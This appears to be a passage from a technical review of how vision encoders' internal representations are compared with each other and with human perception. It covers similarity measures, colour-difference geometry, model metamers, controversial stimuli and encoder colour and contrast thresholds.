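Representations 1 and 2 trace very different curves, but their noise differs in a way that makes the predicted thresholds the same across the stimulus range. Zhou and colleagues compared them using nine measures, expressed as dissimilarities so that 0 means a perfect match. Linear CKA gave 0.99 and CCA gave 0.97. Anyone relying on these scores would conclude that the representations have almost nothing in common, even though both representations predict the same performance in every test of small differences.

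Representations 1 and 3 show the opposite problem. They differ in noise and thresholds, but their average responses are identical, so linear CKA and CCA both give a dissimilarity of 0. A measure that accounts for both the averages and the noise gave 0.17, compared with 24.25 for representations 1 and 2. Zhou and colleagues describe all nine scores for this pair as small, although one variant of CKA gave 0.49.

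CKA can't detect a difference in noise if it is computed only from average responses. Dividing the responses by their noise, as Kriegeskorte and Wei recommend, would make representations 1 and 3 distinguishable. It wouldn't necessarily make representations 1 and 2 look alike, because paths with matching thresholds can bend differently. The toy examples prove that both kinds of disagreement are possible, but they don't show how common either is in trained encoders.

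### Whether small colour differences add up for people

For people, large colour differences seem to be smaller than the sum of the small differences that make them up. Bujack, Teti and colleagues (2022), in *The non-Riemannian nature of perceptual color space*, call this effect diminishing returns. It conflicts with a tradition that goes back to Helmholtz and Schrödinger, who treated colour as a Riemannian space, meaning one in which the distance between two points is the length of the shortest path between them. If colours A, B and C lie in that order on a shortest path, then

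d(A, C) = d(A, B) + d(B, C)

Bujack and colleagues tested this equation with shades of grey. On each trial, a participant saw a reference grey and two others and judged which of the two was more similar to the reference. According to *Maximum likelihood estimation of difference scaling functions for suprathreshold judgments* (2022), the study used 320 of these triads, arranged around five reference greys, and collected 250–300 online responses to each triad.

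The half circle helps to explain how such simple judgements can reveal diminishing returns. Suppose one grey is 5 steps from the reference and another is 10. If distances add up, choosing between them is as easy as choosing between greys 20 and 25 steps away. If people instead respond to the straight-line distances across a half circle, the gap is 0.46 for the first pair but only 0.22 for the second, so they should make more mistakes when both greys are far from the reference.

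In *Proximity matters* (2022), a commentary on the study, Brainard describes the two models that Bujack and colleagues compared. The first placed the greys along a line, spaced to best predict the answers, and added up the distances between them. The second also passed each distance through a curve before comparing it with another. The second model predicted new answers substantially better, and its curve flattened out at large distances.

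Brainard raised two concerns. First, the equation applies only to a shortest path, and Bujack and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that the greys form one. The assumption is plausible, since it would be odd if the shortest route from one grey to another went through a colour and back. Second, they pooled many people's answers, and pooled answers might violate the equation even if each person's own answers satisfied it.

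*Toward the validation of crowdsourced experiments for lightness perception* (2024) partly addresses the second concern. It repeated the grey experiment in person, fitted the models to all but one participant, and tested them on the one left out, doing this for each participant in turn. The results also showed diminishing returns. However, each fitted curve still came from a group, so the results do not fully rule out an effect of pooling.

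*Diminishing Returns in Perceptual Color Space* (Stark, Turton and Bujack, 2025) extended the test to colour, using one line from green to pink and another from blue to orange, both at constant lightness. These lines were the best candidates for shortest paths because two standard colour-difference formulas and earlier data on constant hue roughly agreed about them. Each of 755 participants judged 60 triads, giving about 120 answers per triad. On both lines, accuracy fell as the colours moved further from the reference, and adding a curve for diminishing returns improved the predictions.

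The curve differed between the two lines, and when Stark and colleagues used the curve from one line to predict answers on the other, the predictions became less accurate. Rosenthal describes similarity as a function of the number of JNDs, so he could accept a rule by which colours 20 JNDs apart look less than twice as different as colours 10 JNDs apart. But if the rule changes from one region of colour to another, the number of JNDs alone does not determine how similar two colours look.

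Caution is still warranted because the experiments inferred the size of small differences from the triads and a standard colour formula rather than by counting JNDs. Participants in the 2025 study also learned after each trial whether they were correct, which may have pulled their answers towards whatever scale defined the correct answer.

A more basic difficulty is separating the effect of the curve from that of noise. Both greys in a triad share the same reference, so a flattening curve never changes which one is further away, only how often people answer correctly. If comparisons of large differences are noisier, accuracy would fall in much the same way even if the differences added up perfectly. The fitted models hold the noise constant, so the whole effect appears in the curve. Hong and colleagues did the reverse and attributed all variation in colour thresholds to noise.

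Shortest paths can still be useful even if diminishing returns are real. The half circle produces the same effect, because the straight-line distance between two points s apart along the path is 2 sin(s/2), which grows ever more slowly as s increases. Stark and colleagues mention a sine function among earlier proposals for converting colour distances, and they cite evidence that the shortest paths stay in the same places. *The Geometry of Color in the Light of a Non-Riemannian Space* (2025) builds on this idea by defining hue, saturation and lightness using shortest paths, with a distance measure that allows for diminishing returns.

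### Where counting works, and where the task matters

Counting JNDs works well for at least one visual quantity, the correlation in a scatterplot. As described earlier, the threshold shrinks as the correlation r rises. If it shrinks in a straight line, as k(1/b − r), the number of JNDs between 0 and r is

N(r) = −(1/k) ln(1 − br)

and the position of r on a scale from 0 to 1 is ln(1 − br)/ln(1 − b). With b = 0.94, a correlation of 0.5 should look like only 0.23.

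*The nature of correlation perception in scatterplots* estimated b from discrimination tests and from people's direct estimates of how strong the correlations looked. Both methods gave 0.94 for dots with a uniform distribution, and they also agreed well for dots with a normal distribution. However, correlation has only one dimension, and both ends of its scale are fixed. Placing a plot on that scale is also a different task from judging which of two large differences is larger.

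Researchers disagree about whether different tasks reveal the same underlying map. *Perceptual spaces and their symmetries* (2020) builds a Riemannian colour distance from how easily neighbouring colours can be told apart, and argues that the geometry stays the same across experimental methods. If the space has no curvature, coordinates can be chosen so that this distance is the ordinary straight-line distance.

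Ennis and Zaidi (2019), in *Geometrical structure of perceptual color space*, found instead that the structure depended on the mental representation people used to judge similarity. They asked people to find the colour midway between two others, then checked the answers using Varignon's theorem, which states that the midpoints of any quadrilateral's sides form a parallelogram. If the structure does vary in this way, counting JNDs could match people's judgements in one task and fail in another, even if the thresholds are correct.

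Better data are now available for testing this. *An empirical three-dimensional metric field for color space* (Koenderink, van Doorn and colleagues, 2026) maps sensitivity around 35 colours spread through the range a screen can display. Eight observers adjusted a disk's colour in 14 directions from each of these colours until it looked clearly different in quality from its surround. The resulting ellipsoids changed smoothly across colour space and agreed closely between observers, apart from an overall scale factor for each person.

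An experimenter could use this map to calculate the length of a path between almost any two displayable colours, then compare it with judgements of the whole difference. But the steps are about ten times the size of ordinary thresholds, so each may already be shorter than the path it spans. On the half circle, ten threshold steps cover 1.00 along the path but only 0.96 in a straight line. Koenderink and colleagues argue that the standard colour formula, CIEDE2000, is not a consistent measure of distance across the whole space. Stark and colleagues used it to construct their triads and as a baseline, so some of the difference between their two lines could come from the formula.

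### Stretching at category boundaries

Even where small steps add up, the number of steps depends on what the system has learned. For example, English speakers can tell a "ba" from a "da" more easily than they can tell apart two versions of "ba" that differ physically by the same amount, an effect psychologists call categorical perception.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2021), in *Categorical Perception*, found the same pattern in networks trained to classify images, including handwritten digits and photographs of cats and dogs. They made series of inputs that changed gradually from one category to another and measured the cosine distance between the network's states for neighbouring inputs. After training, these distances were larger near the category boundary than well inside a category. The effect was stronger in deeper layers and sometimes absent in the first hidden layer.

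Their theory explains why training should do this. For inputs that vary along one dimension x, with probability density p(x), it gives the cost of an inefficient representation as

C = ½ ∫ [F_cat(x)/F_code(x)] p(x) dx

F_code is the Fisher information of the noisy states, so it is the local metric along x. F_cat measures how quickly the probability of each category changes with x. The loss is highest where these probabilities change quickly but the states do not, so an efficient network is more sensitive to changes in x near the category boundary.

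For example, suppose two equally common categories have normal distributions along x, centred on −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. The probability that an input belongs to the upper category is q = 1/(1 + e^(−2x)), and F_cat is 4q(1 − q). F_cat is 1 at the boundary, x = 0, but only 0.07 at x = 2. If F_code matched F_cat exactly, the threshold at x = 2 would be 3.8 times as large as at the boundary. A walk from −1 to 1, which crosses the boundary, would take 2.9 times as many steps as a walk from 1 to 3, although both cover the same distance in x.

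*Category learning in deep neural networks*, a later paper by Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, extends the theory to networks with many layers and inputs that vary in several dimensions. It finds that F_cat peaks exactly at the boundary when the categories are equally variable, as in this example. Otherwise, the peak usually lies slightly to one side.

A count of JNDs in such a network therefore partly reflects the labels in its training data. A network trained to separate dog breeds should have more JNDs between a spaniel and a terrier than one trained only to separate dogs from cats, even if both were trained on the same photographs. Straight-line distance doesn't remove this influence, because stretching a region usually also moves its ends apart. The theory covers networks trained to classify, so it does not directly predict where an encoder trained without labels will be most sensitive.

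Rosenthal would not consider stretching a flaw, since he expects quality spaces to vary with each individual's ability to discriminate. But categories may also affect large differences in ways that thresholds don't capture. *Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects* (2024) found that the influence of colour categories grows with the size of the difference. Local stretching alone would tend to weaken that influence as differences grow, because crossing a boundary adds a limited number of extra steps, which make up a smaller share of the total when the difference is large.

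### Comparing local metrics across a dataset

A separate local metric for every image gives too many numbers to read. Two methods from 2026 each reduce these numbers to a single score for a pair of networks. Both compare small differences, but neither adds them up step by step from one image to another.

Metric similarity analysis (MSA), which *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* introduced, compares the metrics of two networks at each input. It solves the equation M_A e = λM_B e, as in the method for finding the changes on which two models disagree most, and calculates

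d = 1 − √(λ_min/λ_max)

It then averages d over the inputs. For models A and B of the two-pixel image, the values of λ are 4 and 1, so d is 0.5. If one network is ten times as sensitive as the other in every direction, all the values of λ are equal and d is 0.

The paper illustrates the idea with a flat sheet and the same sheet rolled up like a Swiss roll. Distances along the surface are the same in both, so MSA detects no difference between them, while Procrustes distance and CKA detect a large one. The paper argues that distances along the surface reveal more about a network's computations. That may be true for some questions, but the bend can matter too, as in the half circle, where it determines whether a linear readout can pick out the middle third of the inputs.

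One test of MSA compared networks trained by rich and lazy learning. In lazy learning, a network's internal features barely change from their random starting point, and training mostly adjusts how the network uses them. In rich learning, the features themselves change to suit the task. Rich and lazy networks scored as highly similar on common similarity measures, but MSA distinguished them. This is a good test because researchers had independent reasons to think that the two kinds of network compute differently. It doesn't show that every difference MSA detects is equally important.

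MSA also misses some differences in thresholds. If the inputs vary in only one dimension, there is only one λ at each input, so d is always 0. MSA would therefore find no difference between representations 1 and 3 of Zhou and colleagues, even with their noise included in the metrics. With more dimensions, MSA can detect that a network stretches the region near a category boundary more in one direction than another, but not that it stretches the region equally in every direction.

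Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani take the average before making the comparison. For each network, they choose a set of k directions in which the images can change, restrict each local metric to those directions and average the results over the dataset. They add a small constant to the diagonal so that no direction has zero sensitivity, then solve the same equation for the two averaged metrics. Their Spectral Riemannian Alignment Score (S-RAS) is

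S = exp[−√(Σ(ln λᵢ)²/k)]

A score of 1 means that the averaged metrics are identical. For models A and B, S is about 0.38 if the added constant is negligible. For any mixture of small changes in the chosen directions, the average squared d′ in one network is at most S^(−√k) times that in the other. This factor is 4 for models A and B.

The order of averaging and comparing can have a large effect, as three simple pairs of networks show:

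| Difference between the networks | MSA distance (0 = same) | S-RAS (1 = same) |
|---|---|---|
| One is twice as sensitive to every change | 0 | 0.25 |
| Models A and B of the two-pixel image | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Same average metric, but different metrics for each image | 0.77 | 1.00 |

In the last pair, one network has the metric [1, 0; 0, 1] for every image. The other has [1.9, 0; 0, 0.1] for half the images and [0.1, 0; 0, 1.9] for the rest. The average metrics are identical, so S-RAS finds a perfect match, although the networks respond differently to every image.

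To check that S-RAS detects something real, Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani used it in the layer-matching test described earlier, on small networks with eight layers. It identified the correct layer 71.7% of the time with 16 random directions and 85.1% with 768. With 768 directions from a principal component analysis, it reached 93.8%, close to the 94.4% for linear CKA. They also tested MSA, which they had to simplify to make it practical, and it was correct at most 39.9% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. This isn't a full test of MSA, but the contrast with its success on rich and lazy networks suggests that different measures suit different questions.

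Overall sensitivity accounts for some of the S-RAS result. When Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani removed it and compared only how sensitivity was divided between directions, the best accuracy fell from 93.8% to 78.1%. Overall sensitivity may be less useful for comparing encoders with different designs, because the scale of a layer's activations can be arbitrary.

They also compared networks that had the same architecture but either ordinary training or one of three kinds of adversarial training. The sensitivity summaries showed differences between the two groups, as principal distortions had. Adversarial training directly changes how a network responds to small alterations, so a measure of local sensitivity should detect it. In another experiment, they used the averaged metrics to design smooth distortions that affected one group of networks more than another, and the effect held for new images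 and networks.

S-RAS is unaffected by the shifts that Davari and colleagues used to manipulate CKA. If every cat's state moves by the same amount away from the dogs, the Jacobians don't change, so the score doesn't either. For the same reason, local metrics at the cats and dogs contain no information about how far apart the two groups are. Counting steps could reveal the distance only if there were images in between, and the result would depend on how the encoder represented them.

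## Inputs a model treats as the same, and differences it does not use

A computer screen shows yellow by mixing red and green light. The mixture affects the eye's three types of cone cell much as pure yellow light does, so people can't tell the two apart. Physically different inputs that produce the same state in a system are called metamers for that system.

Vision encoders also have metamers, which are different images that produce nearly the same internal state. Slightly changing an image in a direction where the local metric is zero produces one, because the change barely alters the state. But a metamer can also look nothing like the original image. Experimenters have to construct metamers of this kind, because neither a local metric nor a table of distances between photographs will reveal them.

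### Making a metamer

The experimenter records the activations A that a photograph produces at one layer, then takes an image of random noise, with activations A′, and changes its pixels step by step to reduce

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

At each step, calculus gives the change to the pixels that shrinks this error fastest. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

For example, suppose an image has two pixels and the layer has a single unit that adds them. The photograph is (0.9, 0.1), with an activation of 1, and the noise image is (0.5, 0.3), with an activation of 0.8. The unit responds equally to both pixels, so the procedure raises each by 0.1 and stops at (0.6, 0.4), where the activation is also 1. The pixels still differ by 0.2, as in the noise, rather than by 0.8, as in the photograph. The procedure does not correct this because the difference does not affect the activation. In a real network,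 a metamer that still looks like noise similarly indicates how much information in the image the layer does not use.

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) used this method with 24,000 steps per image. The activations never match exactly, so they kept a metamer only if its match fell outside the range they found among a million random pairs of training images and the network gave it the same label as the photograph. "The same state" therefore means the same within a tolerance, as it does for thresholds.

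A later layer receives only the earlier layer's state, so once two images produce the same state, no later layer can separate them. The set of metamers for a photograph can therefore grow with depth but not shrink. Some networks have shortcuts that carry information past a layer. In these networks, Feather and colleagues matched activations only where all the branches had rejoined.

### Who recognises a metamer

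The human experiments used 400 photographs from 16 categories, such as bears, chairs and trucks. Each photograph or metamer appeared for 0.3 seconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and the participant clicked on one of 16 icons. Guessing would be correct about 6% of the time, while people recognised roughly 89% or more of the unaltered photographs. Feather and colleagues asked participants to choose the category rather than judge whether the metamer looked identical to the photograph, because people may notice details that have nothing to do with naming the object.

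They tested ten networks that had learned to classify objects, including AlexNet and ResNet50. Metamers from the early layers closely resembled the original photographs. People recognized metamers from deeper layers less often, and their accuracy was near chance at the last layers, where many metamers looked like noise. The networks still gave the metamers the same labels as the original photographs.

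Four networks trained without labels gave similar results, so labelled training is not the cause. Training on photographs repainted with misleading textures didn't help. Adversarial training made the metamers much easier to recognise, although still harder than photographs. Randomly altering the training images by the same amount did not have this effect.

Networks do not appear to become reliably more human-like as they become harder to fool. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, robustness to attack did not significantly predict how recognisable the metamers were. Feather and colleagues also compared two equally robust modified versions of AlexNet. The version that smoothed its signals before reducing their resolution produced substantially more recognisable metamers than the other.

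Late-layer metamers from an ordinary ResNet50 were also generally unrecognisable to the other networks in the study. Across 219 network layers, the metamers that other networks recognised were largely the ones that people recognised. If the noise were irrelevant to recognising objects in general, other networks should have ignored it as well, so much of what a network ignores seems to be peculiar to that network.

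These differences hardly show up in standard comparisons with the brain. Across 26 networks, the researchers found no significant relationship between how well a layer predicted activity in a monkey's visual areas and how recognisable its metamers were. The brain comparisons mostly used ordinary images, so they were unlikely to reveal that a network treats a bear and a patch of static as the same.

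A network that only copied its input would pass the metamer test perfectly, so passing does not show that a network resembles human vision. Each person may also have peculiar metamers of their own, which nobody can generate because the method requires access to every activation. Feather and colleagues reply that changes to training and architecture reduced the peculiarities in networks, so a recognition system need not have them. That is a fair point about networks, but it does not show how many peculiarities people have. *MAME* instead uses people's responses to guide the search for human metamers.

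The networks in the 2023 study are now old. A follow-up, *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025), again found that late-layer metamers of single networks were unrecognisable. However, metamers could look natural and recognisable when the image was matched to several convolutional networks, switching between them every few steps. This supports the explanation that the noise comes from quirks of individual networks, because noise that one network ignores may change the state of another. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) extends the method to networks that process graphs.

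### Images that two models read differently

If people can't recognise a network's metamer, that counts against the network as a model of human vision, but it doesn't show which rival model is better. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, built images to decide between rival models. A controversial stimulus is an image to which two models give clearly different responses, so a person's response can't agree with both.

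To find an image that model A classifies as a 7 and model B as a 3, they start from noise and change the pixels to increase

c = min{p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7)}

where p_A(7) is the probability that model A assigns to a 7 being present. Suppose A gives 0.9 for a 7 and 0.1 for a 3, while B gives 0.2 and 0.8. The score is then 0.8. If B gave the same probabilities as A, it would be only 0.1. Golan and colleagues aimed for at least 0.75.

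Their first experiment compared nine models of handwritten digits. Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary ones. The images on which two conventional classifiers disagreed usually looked meaningless to people, which was evidence against both classifiers. The model that best predicted the ratings had learned what images of each digit look like and classified a new image by how well it fitted each digit. For the ordinary images alone, however, the conventional classifiers predicted the ratings better.

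A second experiment used 60 people and seven models trained on small colour photographs. The best model overall was a hybrid that learned both to classify images and to estimate how probable they were. In both experiments, the average of other people's ratings predicted a person's ratings better than even the best model did.

This method makes disagreement between models much easier to test than metamers do. It also avoids an assumption behind many attacks on networks, that a slightly altered image still shows the same thing, because people judge the finished image. But the search uses only the models' final answers. It doesn't show at which layer two models diverge, and it can miss differences between their states that never affect an answer. (Principal distortions, by contrast, can target a chosen layer.)

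### Decodable and used

Metamers are images that a layer fails to separate. The opposite problem arises when a layer separates two images but later layers ignore the difference. Take the encoder from earlier with one unit for colour and one for shape, and let the next layer compute

y = 0 × colour + 1 × shape

A readout of the two units can distinguish red from green perfectly, so a red circle and a green circle produce different states at this layer. The output depends only on shape, so the two circles are metamers at the next layer.

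A difference is decodable if a readout can recover it from the states. It is used if changing only that difference in the states changes what the network does. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) follows a common practical standard under which a pattern of activity counts as a representation only if it meets both conditions. Under that standard, the colour unit above does not represent colour, no matter how accurate the readout is.

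For an encoder, one has to specify what its output is used for. The same vector may go to one program that sorts photographs by colour and another that counts animals, so a difference that has no effect in one may be essential in the other.

Information can also be used without being easy to decode. Lampinen and colleagues give the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. Every step depends on the hidden information, but a simple readout of the intermediate results would find nothing. The method is too slow for most practical purposes, and there is no reason to think that vision encoders work this way, but it proves that a failed readout can't rule out use.

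### Changing a state and watching the output

To test whether a network uses a feature, an experimenter can alter the state and let the remaining layers run as usual. One way is to shift the state in the direction associated with the feature:

h′ = h + α(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here μ₁ is the average state when the feature is present, μ₀ is the average when it is absent, and α sets the size of the shift.

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tried this on a small network that received 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, and gave two answers. The easy answer was the value of one input, and the hard answer was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. Shifting the states along the easy feature's direction could reverse every easy answer without changing any hard ones. Shifting them along the hard feature's direction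 could likewise reverse every hard answer without changing any easy ones, unless the shift was extremely large. The network therefore used both directions, each for a different answer.

Another test removes a direction. If u is a vector of length 1 and m is the average state, then

h′ = h − [uᵀ(h − m)]u

replaces each state's position along u with the average position. In the colour and shape example, removing colour turns the red triangle's state from (1, 1) into (0.5, 1), and the output stays at 1. Removing shape gives (1, 0.5), and the output becomes 0.5 for triangles and circles alike.

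Either test can mislead when features occur together. Suppose every triangle in the image set is red and every circle is green. The average states for red and green images are then (1, 1) and (0, 0), so the direction calculated for colour is (1, 1). Shifting a state in that direction changes the output, but only because the direction includes shape. Lampinen and colleagues avoided this by making their features statistically independent. That is much harder with photographs, because features of real objects often occur together, as when bananas are usually yellow.

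A large shift can also produce a state unlike any that a real image would cause, and the output may change because the later layers are malfunctioning. Comparing the result with that of an equally large shift in a random direction helps to detect this. If two groups of units carry the same information and the later layers can use either, removing one may not change the output, even though the network normally uses that group.

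A more general limitation is that experimenters only test directions they have already found. Lampinen and colleagues point out that common search methods favour directions along which states vary widely. An intervention can confirm that such a direction matters, but it doesn't show that experimenters have found every direction that matters. A strong intervention may also overwhelm other features that normally contribute to the same output, making one mechanism look like the only one.

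### The same outputs from different states

Differences that a network does not use can greatly change its similarity map. For example, suppose the colour and shape encoder had a third unit, with an activation of 10 for the red circle and the green triangle and 0 for the other two images. If the next layer gave this unit a weight of zero, it couldn't affect the output. The red circle and the green triangle would still be 1.41 apart, which was the largest distance in the original square, but each would now be 10.05 from both of the other images. The pairs that were closest would become the furthest apart, so the RSA correlation between the old and new tables would be −1. The linear CKA would be 0.01, although the two networks would always give the same answer.

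Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much freedom of this kind a network has. Their main case is a network with two layers of weights and no non-linear function:

ŷ = W₂W₁x

The states are W₁x. If they are rotated or stretched, the next layer can compensate. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, while the table of products between states becomes XᵀW₁ᵀQᵀQW₁X instead of XᵀW₁ᵀW₁X, where each column of X is one input. A network can also carry information that is irrelevant to the task and cancel it in the second layer. Braun and colleagues derived equations for every solution that minimises the training error. For a task that involved placing items in a hierarchy, they chose a solution whose states form the outline of an elephant when plotted.

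Conversely, changing only W₂ alters the network's function but not its states, so a perfect similarity score between two networks' states doesn't establish that they have the same function.

They then asked what might force a network's states to reflect its task. Good performance on new data does not, because many different sets of states allow it. Nor does resistance to noise in the input, because that depends only on the product W₂W₁. Noise in the weights does constrain the states. For suitably scaled noise, the expected extra error grows with

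‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

and all solutions that minimise this sum have the same table of products between states. To see why, take a single unit with an input of 1, an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1. The sum is 2. With weights of 3 and 1/3 the output is the same, but the sum is 9.11, so small random disturbances of the weights cause about 4.6 times as much squared error.

Minimising the size of the weights also determines a unique table, though generally a different one. RSA can therefore give an imperfect score for two networks that compute the same function, even when each has an efficient solution. Braun and colleagues found that, for less constrained solutions, RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably while the networks' outputs stayed the same. A readout trained on one set of states soon failed as the states changed.

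The equations apply only to linear networks, but some freedom remains in non-linear ones. Braun and colleagues trained a non-linear network with 1,024 hidden units on handwritten digits. They then rearranged its states for 1,024 of the training images until the activations, displayed as a picture, resembled two elephants. The network still predicted the same label for every training image.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce elephants. When the same network started from small weights, it developed states clearly organised by digit, and researchers have often found that training favours solutions with small weights. The elephant is still a warning that any match between a network's states and its function depends on how the network came to have those states.

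### Simple features that take up too much of the map

Even ordinary training can make some features far more prominent than their role would suggest. In the small network with an easy and a hard answer, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the states just before the output, while the hard feature explained only about 5%. Yet the network gave both answers perfectly on new inputs, and each feature determined exactly one of them.

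These percentages mean that the average states for the two values of the easy feature are about three times as far apart as those for the hard feature (√(50/5) ≈ 3.2), roughly matching the 3-by-1 rectangle used earlier. In a plot of the main directions of variation, the states formed two clear clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and the hard feature had almost no visible effect.

Lampinen and colleagues traced part of the imbalance to the order of learning. Networks learn simple features sooner, and training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. A hard feature can also be computed in several ways that produce different intermediate patterns, which spreads its variance over more directions. Features present in 10% of the training examples also took up less variance than equally hard ones present in 50%, although the network learned both perfectly.

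The results for vision were less consistent. The researchers trained networks to identify the colour, texture and shape of objects in artificial images. In plain convolutional networks, colour dominated the states at the final pooling layer, as one might expect, since a single pixel can reveal it. In ResNets, which have shortcuts between layers, shape dominated, even though colour was still the easiest to learn. When the images contained three objects and the networks also had to determine whether two of them matched, both kinds of network represented simple properties more strongly than relations. An encoder's map may well exaggerate some features, but testing is needed to know which ones.

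This affects comparisons between networks. *Representation biases* describes networks trained on the easy feature, the hard feature, or both. Measured by RSA, the networks trained on both closely resembled those trained on only the easy feature and differed greatly from those trained on only the hard one. Networks trained on only the hard feature weren't even particularly similar to each other. RSA would therefore be a poor guide to which networks did the same task.

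### What an unused difference leaves standing

Suppose an encoder separates two shades of blue, but the program attached to it never responds to the difference. The map shows that this layer separates the shades under the chosen noise. It doesn't show that the program uses the difference, or that another system with a similar map must work the same way. Later stages that receive only these noisy states can't distinguish the shades better than the best possible readout of those states.

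Finding that the layer does not separate two images supports a stronger conclusion, because no later stage that depends only on this layer can separate them either, however it was trained. Metamers provide this kind of evidence to the extent that their states match.

Differences that a model does not use now may also matter later. As described earlier, retraining a very small part of a vision-language model greatly improved its matching of object parts without changing the encoder, so the relevant differences must already have been available in the encoder's states. For an encoder meant to serve many programs, a map of the available differences is useful even when no single program uses all of them.

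Researchers can also weight a map of internal states by how much each difference affects the model's output. The calculation that gives the local metric also works from a middle layer to the output, and shows which small changes in the state affect that output. In the colour and shape example, it would give colour a weight of zero, so the map would show only shape. The weighted map applies only to the output used to calculate it, and like any local metric it may miss the effects of larger changes.

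Lampinen and colleagues also defend the study of representations, despite their own results. The prominent easy feature did control one of the network's answers, and the networks trained on both features resembled those trained on the easy one because they shared part of the same computation. The size of a difference can also matter in itself. Much smaller shifts could reverse the hard answers, so the map is right about which feature is easier to disturb. The main danger is treating a map as complete. A researcher who looked only at the strongest signals in that network would have found the easy feature and could easily have missed half of what the network did.

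## Comparing model thresholds with human thresholds

Researchers have thoroughly measured human thresholds for colour, contrast and tilt. An encoder with similar thresholds would lose roughly the same fine detail that people do. Several groups have looked for such a match. In the largest study of colour, every encoder scored below chance.

### Colour thresholds in 50 encoders

In July 2026, Ehab and colleagues tested 50 encoders on plain patches of colour. They described the colours in CIELAB, a standard system with one coordinate for lightness and two for colour. The a* coordinate runs from green to red, and b* runs from blue to yellow. A colour's chroma is its distance from grey on the a*b* plane. They used 18 reference colours and chroma levels of 5, 20, 60 and 80, from nearly grey to vivid, at constant luminance.

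Ehab and colleagues used the CIEDE2000 formula to draw an ellipse around each reference colour, marking where people should begin to notice a difference. They then drew a circle with a radius twice the ellipse's longer semi-axis and sampled 500 colours from the circle, 250 inside the ellipse and 250 outside.

For each encoder, they compared the state for every sampled colour with the state for the reference, using cosine similarity, and selected the 250 colours with the closest states. If G is the set of colours inside the human ellipse and P is the encoder's selection, the score is

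IoU = (number of colours in both G and P) / (number in G or P or both)

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they share nothing. Because P always contains 250 colours, the score can't show whether an encoder is more or less sensitive than people overall. An encoder that became ten times less sensitive to every change would still select the same colours. The study therefore compares the shapes of neighbourhoods around a colour, not the sizes of thresholds.

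AIM-v2, an encoder trained on paired images and text, had the highest average score, at about 0.22. Other encoders trained this way scored near the bottom. Encoders trained without labels generally did better than those trained on labelled images, although the study lists only six of the former and 40 of the latter. VGG16 remained competitive despite being much older and smaller than many of the others. Scores were lowest for blues, and the ranking of the encoders changed little across hues and chroma levels.

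Ehab and colleagues conclude that current training does not naturally produce human-like colour thresholds. This conclusion assumes that an overlap of 0.22 is low but meaningful.

### Worse than guessing

If 250 of the 500 colours were picked at random, an average of 125 would lie inside the ellipse. The selected colours and those inside the ellipse would together include 375 different colours, giving a score of 125/375, or one third. Random variation would change the score for one reference colour by only about 0.02 in either direction, and the average over 18 colours by about 0.005. Even the best encoder did much worse than chance. Its score of 0.22 means that only about 90 of its 250 selected colours were inside the ellipse.

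A poor match to human vision can't easily explain this. The reference colour is at the centre of the ellipse and half the sampled colours are close to it, so almost any encoder that responds smoothly should select many of them. For an ellipse twice as long as it is wide, straight-line distance on the a*b* plane would score about 0.86. An encoder that responded only to changes along the ellipse's long axis, where people are least sensitive, would still score about 0.52. Irregular responses could lower the score towards one third, but there is no obvious reason for them to lower it further.

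The most likely explanation is that the calculation differed from the published description. Ehab and colleagues say they sampled the circle uniformly, but the circle has at least four times the area of the ellipse, so uniform sampling would put at most a quarter of the colours inside the ellipse. If they did sample this way and still selected the nearest 250, an ellipse twice as long as it is wide would contain about 63 colours. Guessing would then score 0.11 and the highest possible score would be 0.25, so 0.22 would be close to perfect. Nothing in the study establishes that this happened, but the meaning of the score depends heavily on how the colours were sampled.

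The study gives no chance level or simple baseline and does not explain scores below one third. It says that the smaller ellipses at low chroma make high scores easier, which would not be true if the two sets were always equal in size. Until someone recalculates the scores, they can't support a conclusion about whether encoders have human-like colour thresholds.

The maps of similarity around each reference colour are more informative. They show that encoders respond more strongly in some colour directions than in others and that the pattern changes with hue. For DINOv2 and some others, the direction of least change often followed the long axis of the human ellipse. This partly agrees with *Alignment of color discrimination in humans and image segmentation networks* (Hernández-Cámara, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues, 2024), which found that networks trained to divide photographs into labelled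 regions tolerated changes in the colour of the lighting within an ellipsoid oriented much like one of MacAdam's ellipses. *Vision Language Models Inherit Human Color Perception* found that CIEDE2000 also predicted the answers of two vision-language models better than distances between pixel values did, though those thresholds came from questioning the models.

### Contrast sensitivity

Contrast is how much the light and dark parts of a pattern differ from their average brightness. People see fine and coarse stripes less well than stripes of medium width. Their sensitivity, which is 1 divided by the threshold contrast, peaks at about 2 to 4 cycles per degree of visual angle, where a cycle is one light and one dark stripe. Someone who can just detect a contrast of 0.5% has a sensitivity of 200.

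Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human visual system?*, looked for this pattern in 45 encoders. Their main stimulus was a Gabor patch, a set of soft-edged stripes that fades out towards the sides. They compared the state for each patch, F_T, with the state for a uniform grey image, F_R, using the angle between them:

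S = (1/π) arccos[F_T · F_R / (‖F_T‖ ‖F_R‖)]

S is 0 when the two states point in the same direction. Cai and colleagues drew lines of equal S on a graph of contrast against stripe width and checked whether any of them followed the human threshold curve, instead of choosing a cut-off on S.

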